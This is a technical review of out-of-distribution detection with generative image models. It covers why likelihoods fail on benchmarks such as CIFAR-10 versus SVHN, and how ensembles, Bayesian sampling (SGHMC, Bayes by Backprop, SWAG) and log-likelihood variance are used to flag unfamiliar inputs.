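# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with ensembles of generative models and the variance of their log-likelihoods

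## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a model's likelihood

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the distribution that produced the system's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). This matters because a neural network returns an answer for any input. A classifier trained to sort photographs of animals will label a house number as an animal, often with high confidence. A detector in front of the classifier can hold such inputs back.

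Many detectors use a generative model, which estimates the probability distribution of the training data. The model assigns each input a probability, or a density if the input is continuous, and the logarithm of that number is the input's log-likelihood. The obvious rule is to flag inputs with a low log-likelihood. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) traces this rule to Christopher Bishop, who proposed it in 1994 and got it to work on 16-dimensional feature vectors, where a model trained on four classes flagged data from a fifth. On images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the rule can fail completely. Ensembles of generative models are one attempt to fix this.

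### One input, one score, one threshold

The detector must judge each input on its own. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives the example of a service that answers anonymous users over the internet, where each user may draw from a different distribution and send only one request. Batches are easier because an average over many inputs reveals a shift too small to notice in one. The developer also has no OOD examples at training time. With such examples, the developer could train an ordinary classifier to separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, but it would learn only about the anomalies in its training set, which is little use when anomalies are rare or an adversary invents them.

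The detector still needs a score and a threshold. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the usual procedure, which is to compute the log-likelihoods of held-out in-distribution images and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate. A threshold at the 5th percentile will flag about 5% of in-distribution inputs. In-distribution data is enough to set the threshold, as Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) note in *The Signal in the Noise*, but it can't be used to estimate how many OOD inputs the detector will miss.

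Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, under a mild condition, every score has some set of OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing, even if it uses the true training distribution. They illustrate this with samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Each sample is moved around a circle centered on the origin until it reaches the diagonal. The moved points all lie on one line, unlike the original samples, but their log-densities under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution because their distances from the origin haven't changed. A claim that a detector works therefore means little unless it specifies the OOD inputs.

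### Models that supply a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, treats an image as a sequence of pixel values and predicts each value from the ones before it. The image's exact log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the actual values.

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. Training pushes the vectors for training images towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

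$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The term with $p_Z$ measures how probable the vector is under the Gaussian, and the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. This likelihood is exact too. Glow and RealNVP are well-known flows. Newer flow-matching models replace the stack of layers with a differential equation that turns noise into images. Running the equation backwards from an image gives its likelihood.

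A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a hidden vector. Its exact likelihood is an integral over all possible hidden vectors, which cannot be computed directly. Researchers instead use a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which they can tighten by importance sampling. This involves drawing several hidden vectors, weighting each by how well it accounts for the image, and averaging. Choi and colleagues used 16 samples per image.

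Papers on image models often report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a difference of one bit per dimension equals about 2,130 nats for the whole image.

### The benchmarks and the AUROC

The same few image collections recur in nearly every experiment:

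- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32×32 pixels, in ten categories of animals and vehicles.
- SVHN has roughly 100,000 colour images of house numbers from Google Street View, also 32×32.
- CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers usually shrink to match the other two.
- MNIST has handwritten digits and FashionMNIST has items of clothing, both in grey at 28×28 pixels.

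"Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN" means the model learned from CIFAR-10's training images, and the detector must separate CIFAR-10 images not used in training (in-distribution) from SVHN images (OOD).

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. Suppose a model gives three in-distribution images log-likelihoods of −90, −100 and −110, and two OOD images −105 and −120. The in-distribution image has the higher log-likelihood in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is −110 against −105), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value near zero means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the rule would then give a good detector, but nobody would know to reverse it without OOD examples.

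### The 2018 finding

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they trained on. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10's test images and 2.39 on SVHN's house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the average house number got a log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image. Training on FashionMNIST gave the same pattern, with 2.96 on clothing and 1.83 on MNIST digits. A PixelCNN and a VAE behaved similarly. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

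The failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images, and its likelihood detects CIFAR-10 images very well. Later measurements show the same asymmetry in other models, including the flow-matching models that Bomatter and colleagues trained in 2026. The figures below come from their work, from Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, and from Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

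| Model | AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | AUROC, trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.088 | 0.983 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.126 | 0.979 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| Residual flow | 0.026 | 0.997 | Kim and Yoon |
| Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.980 | Bomatter and colleagues |

Results on other dataset pairs are less consistent. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, the flow-matching model is at chance (0.496). Trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, Schirrmeister and colleagues' Glow scores 0.15, while Kim and Yoon's residual flow scores 0.88. The two groups prepared the images differently (Kim and Yoon enlarged them and copied the grey channel three times), so the scores are not directly comparable, but the failure clearly depends on more than the two datasets.

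### Density is not mass

Part of the surprise comes from treating a density as a probability. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, so in many dimensions a low-density region can be more probable than a high-density one because its volume is so much larger.

A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, has its highest density at the origin but almost never produces a sample near it. Its log-density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2. The squared distance of a sample is the sum of 784 squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1, so the sum stays close to 784 and the distance close to 28, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly every sample lands between 26 and 30. The log-density at radius 28 is 392 nats lower than at the origin, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would rate the origin as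 the most normal input.

The thin shell around radius 28 is this distribution's typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is within a small margin of the average, or entropy. The typical set holds nearly all of the probability but can leave out the points of highest density.

### Why the likelihood fails

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that SVHN images are to a CIFAR-10 model roughly what the origin is to a high-dimensional Gaussian, a point of high density that samples almost never land near. This would explain why a CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers high likelihoods but never generates them. Similarly, the all-black image had the highest density of all the inputs tested on a FashionMNIST model, yet the model never generates one. On this view, the model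 may be fine, and the mistake is to flag only inputs with low likelihood. The remedy is to flag an input whose log-likelihood is too far from the training average in either direction. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same mismatch between a model's high-density region and its typical set, where its samples tend to fall.

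The 2018 paper had already given a related explanation based on variance. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less, so its images "sit inside" CIFAR-10's, closer to the middle. For a simplified Glow whose determinant is the same for every input, a second-order approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. Greying images, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood.

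Bomatter and colleagues found that the two-sided rule raises the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.790 when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on SVHN, but scores only 0.421 on CelebA. CIFAR-10 images vary widely in log-likelihood, so many CelebA faces are closer to the CIFAR-10 average than many CIFAR-10 images are. Zhang and colleagues also object to the principle behind the rule. In long strings of independent bits, each 1 with probability 75%, the string of all ones is the most probable, yet the typical set excludes it. Replacing one of the typical strings with the string of all ones gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so it is unclear why the typical set, rather than this one, should define which inputs count as familiar.

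Other researchers have found that, in practice, the likelihood mostly measures texture. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories), SVHN and a broad collection of 80 million small images. Any two of these models ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96. A crude score based only on the difference between each pixel and its neighbours correlated above 0.83 with the Glow likelihoods. Schirrmeister's group also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The hybrid looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlates below 0.05 with that image's likelihood and above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes.

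Kirichenko and colleagues identified one way that flows come to assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar images. Each layer of a RealNVP or Glow transforms some of the pixels using a prediction from the rest, and the likelihood is high when the prediction is good. Neighbouring pixels are usually enough for a good prediction, so a flow trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of a handwritten digit well. The networks can separate the datasets if trained explicitly to do so, but ordinary likelihood training does not teach them to. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which favour local patterns, with fully connected layers, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, although the model fitted clothing much worse (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9). *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models also favour simple images,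 assigning their highest densities to blurry or cartoon-like ones even when the training data contains no cartoons.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihood of OOD inputs to estimation error. The true CIFAR-10 distribution should never produce a house number, so its density there should be zero, and a model that assigns high density there is wrong. This error can have very little effect on the training loss. Suppose there are a million in-distribution images, all equally probable, and 10,000 OOD images with true probability zero. If a model moves 1% of the total probability onto the OOD images, each of them has probability 1 in a million, while each in-distribution image has 0.99 in a million. Every OOD image now ranks above every in-distribution image, but the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data has fallen only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 OOD images instead of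 10,000, the same reversal lowers it by only about 0.0001 nats, and samples from the model would look excellent.

An identity from Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem, which Kim and Yoon build on, makes the disagreement precise. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the OOD distribution, $p_\theta$ for the model, H for entropy and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

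$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The left side should be positive. Simple images have low entropy, so H(Q) − H(P) is negative when SVHN is the OOD set and positive when the roles are reversed, which explains the asymmetry. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to the SVHN images to raise their entropy, and the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very low to nearly 1.

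If the model is perfect, KL(P‖$p_\theta$) is zero and KL(Q‖$p_\theta$) becomes KL(Q‖P), which is infinite if P gives house numbers zero density. In that case the model would never fail, however simple the OOD images. Low entropy can therefore explain a perfect model's failure only if the two distributions overlap. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the density is above zero everywhere and show that some invertible re-encoding of the data will then produce almost any ranking of densities. Zhang and colleagues answer that no re-encoding can give positive density to a point that had zero density. They concede that no one can test whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers positive density.

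Still, the near-identical rankings are evidence for estimation error. The true distributions of animals and vehicles, house numbers, and small images in general probably would not rank images the same way, so at least some of those models must be wrong in the same direction. The texture findings then show what form the error takes.

### Comparing several models

If a high likelihood on an unfamiliar input is an error, models trained separately on the same data might make different errors, and an ensemble could detect the input from the differences. But if typicality fully explains the high likelihoods, accurate models would all assign a high density to an image of a house number, and comparing them would not help. Comparing them would also help little if they shared a bias towards texture. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models and saw almost no change.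 Choi and colleagues instead penalised disagreement directly by subtracting the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean, a quantity they called WAIC.

A single log-likelihood cannot separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. A photograph of gravel, for example, has a low log-likelihood under any good model because the position of each stone is close to random. More photographs of gravel would not make the next one predictable, and well-trained models should agree on how improbable it is. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. The CIFAR-10 training images do little to determine what density an image of a house number should have, so models that fit those images equally well can assign it different densities. Training the models on images of house numbers would bring these densities closer together. The spread of log-likelihoods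 across several models is an attempt to measure epistemic uncertainty on its own.

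## How the ensemble members are made

An ensemble can measure uncertainty about the right model only if its members are different models that all fit the training data well. The two main ways to get such members are to train several models from scratch, or to train once and draw many sets of weights from an approximate posterior. The choice affects what the spread of the members' log-likelihoods measures, and often determines whether the ensemble has 5 members or 200.

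### Training from different starting points

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, designed their recipe for classifiers and for networks that predict a number:

1. Choose one architecture and a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. The log-likelihood is such a loss, so a generative model trained in the ordinary way already meets this requirement.
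2. Give each of M networks its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently for each. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel.
4. Average the probabilities that the networks predict.

All ensemble members have the same architecture, training data and loss, and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. This is enough to produce different networks because the loss has many local minima, and different starting points lead to different ones. Optionally, the members can also be trained on slightly perturbed copies of the examples.

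Choi and colleagues applied the same method to generative models. They trained five models per dataset from different initialisations, each on the full training set without resampling. They trained each VAE for MNIST and FashionMNIST for 5,000 steps, and each Glow for CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps on a single GPU. They treated the five models as if they were samples from a posterior, an assumption that needs its own justification.

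VAEs add a second source of variance. The estimate of a VAE's likelihood relies on randomly drawn hidden vectors, so scoring the same image twice with the same VAE gives two slightly different numbers. Some of the variance across five VAEs is therefore estimation noise, which drawing more hidden vectors would reduce. Glow computes likelihoods exactly, so its scores don't have this noise.

### Resampling the data

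An older way to make members differ is to give each one different data. In the bootstrap, each member trains on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available. Some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.632,$$

so a member trained on a bootstrap sample of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images sees only about 31,600 different ones.

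Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their ensembles worse. They suggest that neural networks already differ enough because of their initial weights, so resampling mostly leaves each network with fewer distinct training examples. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in deep learning, reports no improvement from the bootstrap. Neither result comes from generative models, though the loss of data would affect generative models too.

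The jackknife fits each ensemble member to the data with a different example left out. Choi and colleagues used it for a toy ensemble of ten Gaussians fitted to samples from a Gaussian. Random initialisation would have produced identical members, because fitting a Gaussian to the same data always gives the same mean and covariance, so the members had to be fitted to different data.

Any two jackknife members share all but two of the N training examples, so they are very similar. If each member is the average of its examples, the variance across members is only 1/(N − 1) of the variance that the average would have across fresh datasets, so statisticians multiply it by N − 1. The bootstrap needs almost no correction. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same examples, so its spread shows how much the result depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples, but not how much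 it depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

### Sampling the weights with a noisy gradient

Bayesian inference begins with a prior p(θ) over the model's weights θ. The posterior p(θ|D) gives more probability to weights under which the training data D is likely. It is convenient to write it in terms of a potential energy U:

$$p(\theta|D) \propto \exp(-U(\theta)), \qquad U(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D} \log p(x|\theta) - \log p(\theta)$$

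Weights that fit the data well have low energy U. Ordinary training looks for one low point of U, while a sampler visits many sets of weights, each with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. Each stored set becomes a member of the ensemble.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples θ by treating it as the position of a puck that slides without friction over a surface of height U. It gives the puck a random push, lets it slide for a while, records its position, and repeats. A computer simulates each slide in small steps, which introduces errors, so an accept-or-reject test after each slide corrects for them. The method is slow on large datasets because each step requires computing the slope of U, which depends on every training example.

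Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, replaced the exact slope with an estimate from a minibatch S, a small random subset of the N examples:

$$\nabla \tilde U(\theta) = -\frac{N}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \nabla \log p(x|\theta) - \nabla \log p(\theta)$$

The factor N/|S| scales the minibatch up to the full dataset. It was 100 in the experiment with handwritten digits, which used 50,000 training images and minibatches of 500.

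This estimate is correct on average, but simply putting it into the old algorithm gives the wrong distribution. The noise acts like a random wind that blows the puck further than it should go, and Chen and colleagues proved that the entropy of the sampled distribution keeps rising as a result. Their remedy is friction. Each step of stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) changes the weights by a velocity v, and changes the velocity by

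$$\Delta v = -\eta \nabla \tilde U(\theta) - \alpha v + \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, 2(\alpha - \hat\beta)\eta\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, α the friction and β̂ an estimate of the noise already present in the gradient. The last term is fresh Gaussian noise with the variance shown. If friction and total noise balance exactly, the sampler converges to the true posterior as the steps become very small. Without the last term, the rule is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so a developer can turn an existing training program into a sampler with few changes.

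The balance is only approximate in practice. The simplest choice is to set β̂ to zero, which ignores the noise in the gradient. Users also keep the step size fixed and skip the accept-or-reject test. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that these shortcuts bias the samples. When the friction doesn't absorb all the noise, the weights scatter too widely, so the spread of log-likelihoods can partly reflect the sampler's settings.

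### The Bayesian variational autoencoder

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) applies SGHMC to VAEs. A VAE has a decoder, with weights θ, that maps a hidden vector z to a distribution over images, and an encoder, with weights φ, that maps an image to a distribution over hidden vectors that could have produced it. Only the decoder and the prior over hidden vectors define the model's likelihood p(x|θ). The encoder makes it practical to train the model and estimate this likelihood.

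The energy U requires log p(x|θ), which a VAE can't compute, so Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato substitute the lower bound that ordinary VAE training maximises:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,\phi)}\big[\log p(x|z,\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,\phi)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p(x|\theta)$$

Here q(z|x,φ) is the encoder's distribution over hidden vectors and p(z) is the prior. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the vectors the encoder proposes. The second term penalizes the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior.

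This substitution changes the distribution that the sampler draws from. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by KL(q(z|x,φ)‖p(z|x,θ)), which measures how far the encoder's distribution over z is from the decoder's true posterior over z. If the current encoder approximates that posterior poorly, the decoder's energy is too high, and the sampler draws that decoder less often than it would under the exact posterior over θ.

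Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato built two variants:

- **Shared encoder.** An ordinary optimiser trains one encoder while SGHMC samples the decoder. The members have different decoders but the same encoder.
- **Both sampled.** SGHMC samples the encoder too, and each member is a matched pair of encoder and decoder. While updating the decoder, the program uses only the latest encoder sample.

The second variant is meant to address the encoder's weakness on unfamiliar images. An encoder trained only on clothing can assign high confidence to the wrong hidden vectors for a handwritten digit. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato concede that a distribution over encoders may seem conceptually odd. With unlimited draws of hidden vectors, the choice of encoder would not affect the estimated likelihood. With a limited number, a poor encoder usually makes the estimate too low, so the spread in the second variant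 reflects both disagreement between decoders and differences in the encoders' accuracy. That could still help a detector if encoders are least accurate on OOD images.

Both variants use Gaussian priors over the weights. The sampler discards the models from an initial burn-in period and then stores one at regular intervals. A run of T epochs (passes through the training data) with a burn-in of B epochs and an interval of D gives

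$$M = \frac{T - B}{D} + 1$$

members. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato set B and D to 1, so 200 epochs would give 200 members. They found these settings robust, but one epoch is a short burn-in. Chen and colleagues discarded the first 50 of 800 passes in their digit experiment. If the earliest stored models are still improving, some of the spread between early and late members reflects training progress, which has little to do with uncertainty about the right model.

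### Fitting a Gaussian over the weights

Another option is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian and draw as many members as needed from it. In *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, Glazunov and Zarras (2022) compared two such approximations against SGHMC. In all three cases they applied the method only to the decoder, trained for 1,000 epochs, and drew 200 models.

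Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight. Each training step draws a set of weights from these Gaussians, computes the loss, and adjusts the means and standard deviations by backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in a neural network. For a VAE, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\Big[\sum_{x} \mathcal{L}(x) + \log p(\theta) - \log q(\theta)\Big]$$

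where q(θ) is the product of all these Gaussians. The first term favours weights that fit the images, and the other two keep the Gaussians from straying far from the prior or shrinking to single points. The program stores σ as log(1 + exp(ρ)), which keeps it positive. Glazunov and Zarras started every ρ at −3, for a σ of about 0.05.

The balance between these terms affects the spread. In Glazunov and Zarras's formula, the sum runs over a single minibatch and, unlike in SGHMC, is not scaled up to the full dataset. If their code does the same, the fitted Gaussians are wider than the full training set would justify, and the members disagree more on every input.

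The other method, Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), gets its Gaussian from an ordinary training run. Gradient descent on minibatches keeps moving around after it has reached a good solution. SWAG saves the weights after each epoch and uses their average as the mean of the Gaussian:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta_t, \qquad d_t = \theta_t - \bar\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t d_t^\top$$

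Here θ_t holds the weights after epoch t, and d_t is their deviation from the average.

For a neural network, the full covariance Σ is far too large to store, so SWAG approximates it from the last epochs of training, 40 in this case.

Bayes by Backprop ignores correlations between weights, while SWAG captures some of them. But both fit a Gaussian around a single solution, and a VAE trained from another starting point might end up with weights that neither Gaussian would produce.

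### Varying the architecture

Ardywibowo, Boluki and colleagues (2020), in *NADS*, also varied the architecture. They kept Glow's overall layout but varied the operations in each block, drawing from a list that included several kinds of convolution, pooling and skip connections. A search then learned a probability for each choice. At every step it sampled four architectures, which shared weights so that none needed training from scratch, and adjusted the probabilities to raise the WAIC score on training images. The search took less than a day on one GPU. The researchers then sampled five architectures, trained each for 150,000 steps, and weighted the ensemble members by their learned probabilities.

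The objective rewards architectures that give training images high log-likelihoods with little variance between models, but it does not reward high variance on unfamiliar images. Ardywibowo and colleagues expected that low variance on familiar images would reduce their overlap with unfamiliar ones, and they report better detection than with a single Glow architecture trained from several starting points.

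One drawback of mixing architectures is that a better architecture tends to assign higher likelihoods to all images of the kind it trained on. This constant advantage adds to the variance even where the differences between members are uninformative. The variance penalty in the search helps reduce this effect.

Members can also be trained to differ. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes repulsive ensembles, which add a training penalty that pushes members towards different but plausible predictions. It lists extending such methods to flows, VAEs and diffusion models as an open direction.

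### Training and test costs

Training five separate models takes five times as much computation as training one. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato expected a Bayesian VAE to need little more computation than an ordinary one, because SGHMC and ordinary training both need one minibatch gradient per step. They noted, however, that the sampler might need more steps to produce varied models. Glazunov and Zarras compared how long each method took to reach the likelihoods of an ordinary VAE. SGHMC and Bayes by Backprop took much longer than ordinary training, while SWAG added almost no time. They conclude that the Bayesian methods have an advantage over training separate models when there would be more than five to train.

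| Method | What varies | Members | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (Choi and colleagues) | Initial weights, order of examples | 5 | 5 times one model |
| Bayes by Backprop (Glazunov and Zarras) | Decoder weights | 200 | Up to 5 times one VAE |
| SGHMC (Glazunov and Zarras) | Decoder weights | 200 | Somewhat less than Bayes by Backprop |
| SWAG (Glazunov and Zarras) | Decoder weights | 200 | Almost the same as one VAE |
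| NADS (Ardywibowo and colleagues) | Architecture and weights | 5 | 5 models, plus under one GPU-day of search |

SWAG was the cheapest method in Glazunov and Zarras's comparison and also the worst detector on the scores that measure disagreement.

Sampling the members does not reduce computation at test time, because every member still has to score every image. With 16 hidden vectors per estimate, 5 VAEs need 80 decoder evaluations for one image, and 200 VAEs need 3,200. Sharing an encoder removes only the repeated encoder evaluations. A detector that must run quickly may therefore be unable to use all the members produced in training.

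### Cheaper ensembles of large models

Training even five large image generators can be too expensive. *EMoE* (2025), a method for measuring uncertainty in text-to-image diffusion models, estimates that training its ensemble from scratch would take about 150,000 GPU-hours per member, at a cost of roughly $600,000. It instead combines already published models, and reports that even four from the same model family disagree usefully. However, published models can differ in their training data. They may then disagree about an image because one of them was trained on many similar images, which makes it unclear which distribution the image is supposed to be outside.

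*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of diffusion ensembles, mentions two other shortcuts that get several members from one training run. Monte Carlo dropout switches off some of the network's units at random on each evaluation, so each evaluation effectively uses a different network. Snapshot ensembles use weights saved at several points during training. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) uses dropout on the grounds that training several large models is prohibitively expensive.

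*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) also discusses hypernetworks, which are auxiliary networks that make the main model's parameters variable but require a more complex model and extra training. It warns that practical approximations to Bayesian inference often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, which would undermine the reason for using an ensemble for OOD detection.

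Evaluating the members still takes a lot of computation even when making them takes little, because a diffusion model runs its network many times to produce one image. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) judges a generated image by producing further versions of it with weights drawn from an approximate posterior. Five extra versions at 50 steps each add 250 network evaluations, but one extra version at 25 steps adds only 25 and still picked out better images than random selection did. The model generated these images itself, whereas an OOD detector has to score images from elsewhere and, if it relies on log-likelihoods, needs one from every member.

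### How many members the variance needs

With few members, the estimated spread is very noisy. The usual estimate of the variance for an input x is

$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(l_m(x) - \bar l(x)\big)^2$$

where l̄(x) is the average of the members' log-likelihoods. Suppose the log-likelihoods are independent draws from a normal distribution with true variance σ². Then (M − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1). Dividing by M − 1 gives the relative standard error of the estimated variance:

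$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(s^2)}{\sigma^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

| Members | Relative standard error | 95% range of estimated over true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.47 to 1.7 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64 to 1.4 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 |

The mean is much easier to estimate than the variance. If the true standard deviation is 50 nats, the mean of five members has a standard error of about 22 nats. The true variance is then 2,500, and its estimate from the same five members has a standard error of nearly 1,800.

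This noise limits how well any variance-based detector can perform. Suppose that every OOD image has exactly twice the true variance of every in-distribution image, and that the estimation errors for different images are independent. With exact variances, the AUROC would be 1. With five members, it is only 0.74, and even a fourfold difference in variance raises it only to 0.90. With 200 members, a twofold difference is enough for an AUROC above 0.999. A poor result from five members is therefore weak evidence that the true variance does not help detect OOD images.

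Real log-likelihoods can depart from these assumptions. If occasional members give extreme values, the estimate is even noisier. With five members, the relative standard error rises from 71% to about 105% for a distribution with an excess kurtosis of 3 (a measure of how heavy its tails are, which is 0 for a normal distribution). The errors for different images are also unlikely to be independent, because the same members score all of them. One unusual member can raise the spread on thousands of images. Testing more images does not average out this effect, but repeating the experiment with newly trained members would reveal it.

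Some researchers divide by M instead of M − 1, so their estimate averages (M − 1)/M of the true variance, which is half for two members and 80% for five. Ardywibowo and colleagues' weighted formula has the same bias when the weights are equal. They observed that the WAIC scores of OOD images fell as they added members, and took this as a sign of better detection. Part of the fall would occur even if the added members were no more informative than the first ones, because the estimated variance grows towards its true value.

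The 10% error in the table does not always apply to 200 posterior samples. Successive models from one SGHMC run resemble each other, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 independent draws. Draws from Bayes by Backprop or SWAG are independent, but they give a precise estimate only of the spread under the fitted Gaussian. That Gaussian may approximate the posterior poorly, and more draws cannot correct this. Five separately trained models can reach solutions that the Gaussian misses, but the estimate of variance between those solutions has an error of about 71%.

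## Averaging the members and penalising their spread

An ensemble gives each input M log-likelihoods, and a detector needs one number to compare with its threshold. The deep-ensemble recipe for classifiers averages the members' probabilities. The same step for generative models gives the averaged likelihood:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{l_m(x)}$$

If the members are samples from the posterior, their average likelihood estimates the Bayesian predictive probability of x, which allows for uncertainty about the weights. This average is sensible for predicting new data from the training distribution, but as an OOD detector it gives almost no protection against a single overconfident member.

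### One member decides the average

A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term and at most M times as large. Dividing by M and taking logarithms gives

$$\max_m l_m(x) - \log M \;\le\; \log \bar p(x) \;\le\; \max_m l_m(x)$$

Suppose four of five members assign an image a log-likelihood of −7,200 nats and the fifth assigns it −6,100. The log of the averaged likelihood is −6,101.6, only log M = log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats below the highest score. If 999 members, rather than four, assigned the image −7,200, it would still be −6,106.9. An image therefore passes the detector if any one member assigns it a high likelihood.

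Averaging works much better for classifiers because their probabilities usually differ far less on a log scale. If one classifier gives a label 98% and four others give it 2%, the average is 21%, which removes the overconfidence. Image likelihoods differ by factors like e^1000, so dividing by five has no visible effect. If only one member gave house numbers the 2,290-nat advantage that Glow showed in 2018, it would take about e^2290 accurate members to cancel it. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato therefore warn that the averaged likelihood remains unreliable on OOD inputs, even though it is the standard Bayesian quantity.

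Averaging also rewards disagreement. Write l̄(x) for the mean of the members' log-likelihoods and v(x) for their variance with divisor M. When the spread is small, expanding the exponentials gives

$$\log \bar p(x) \approx \bar l(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} v(x)$$

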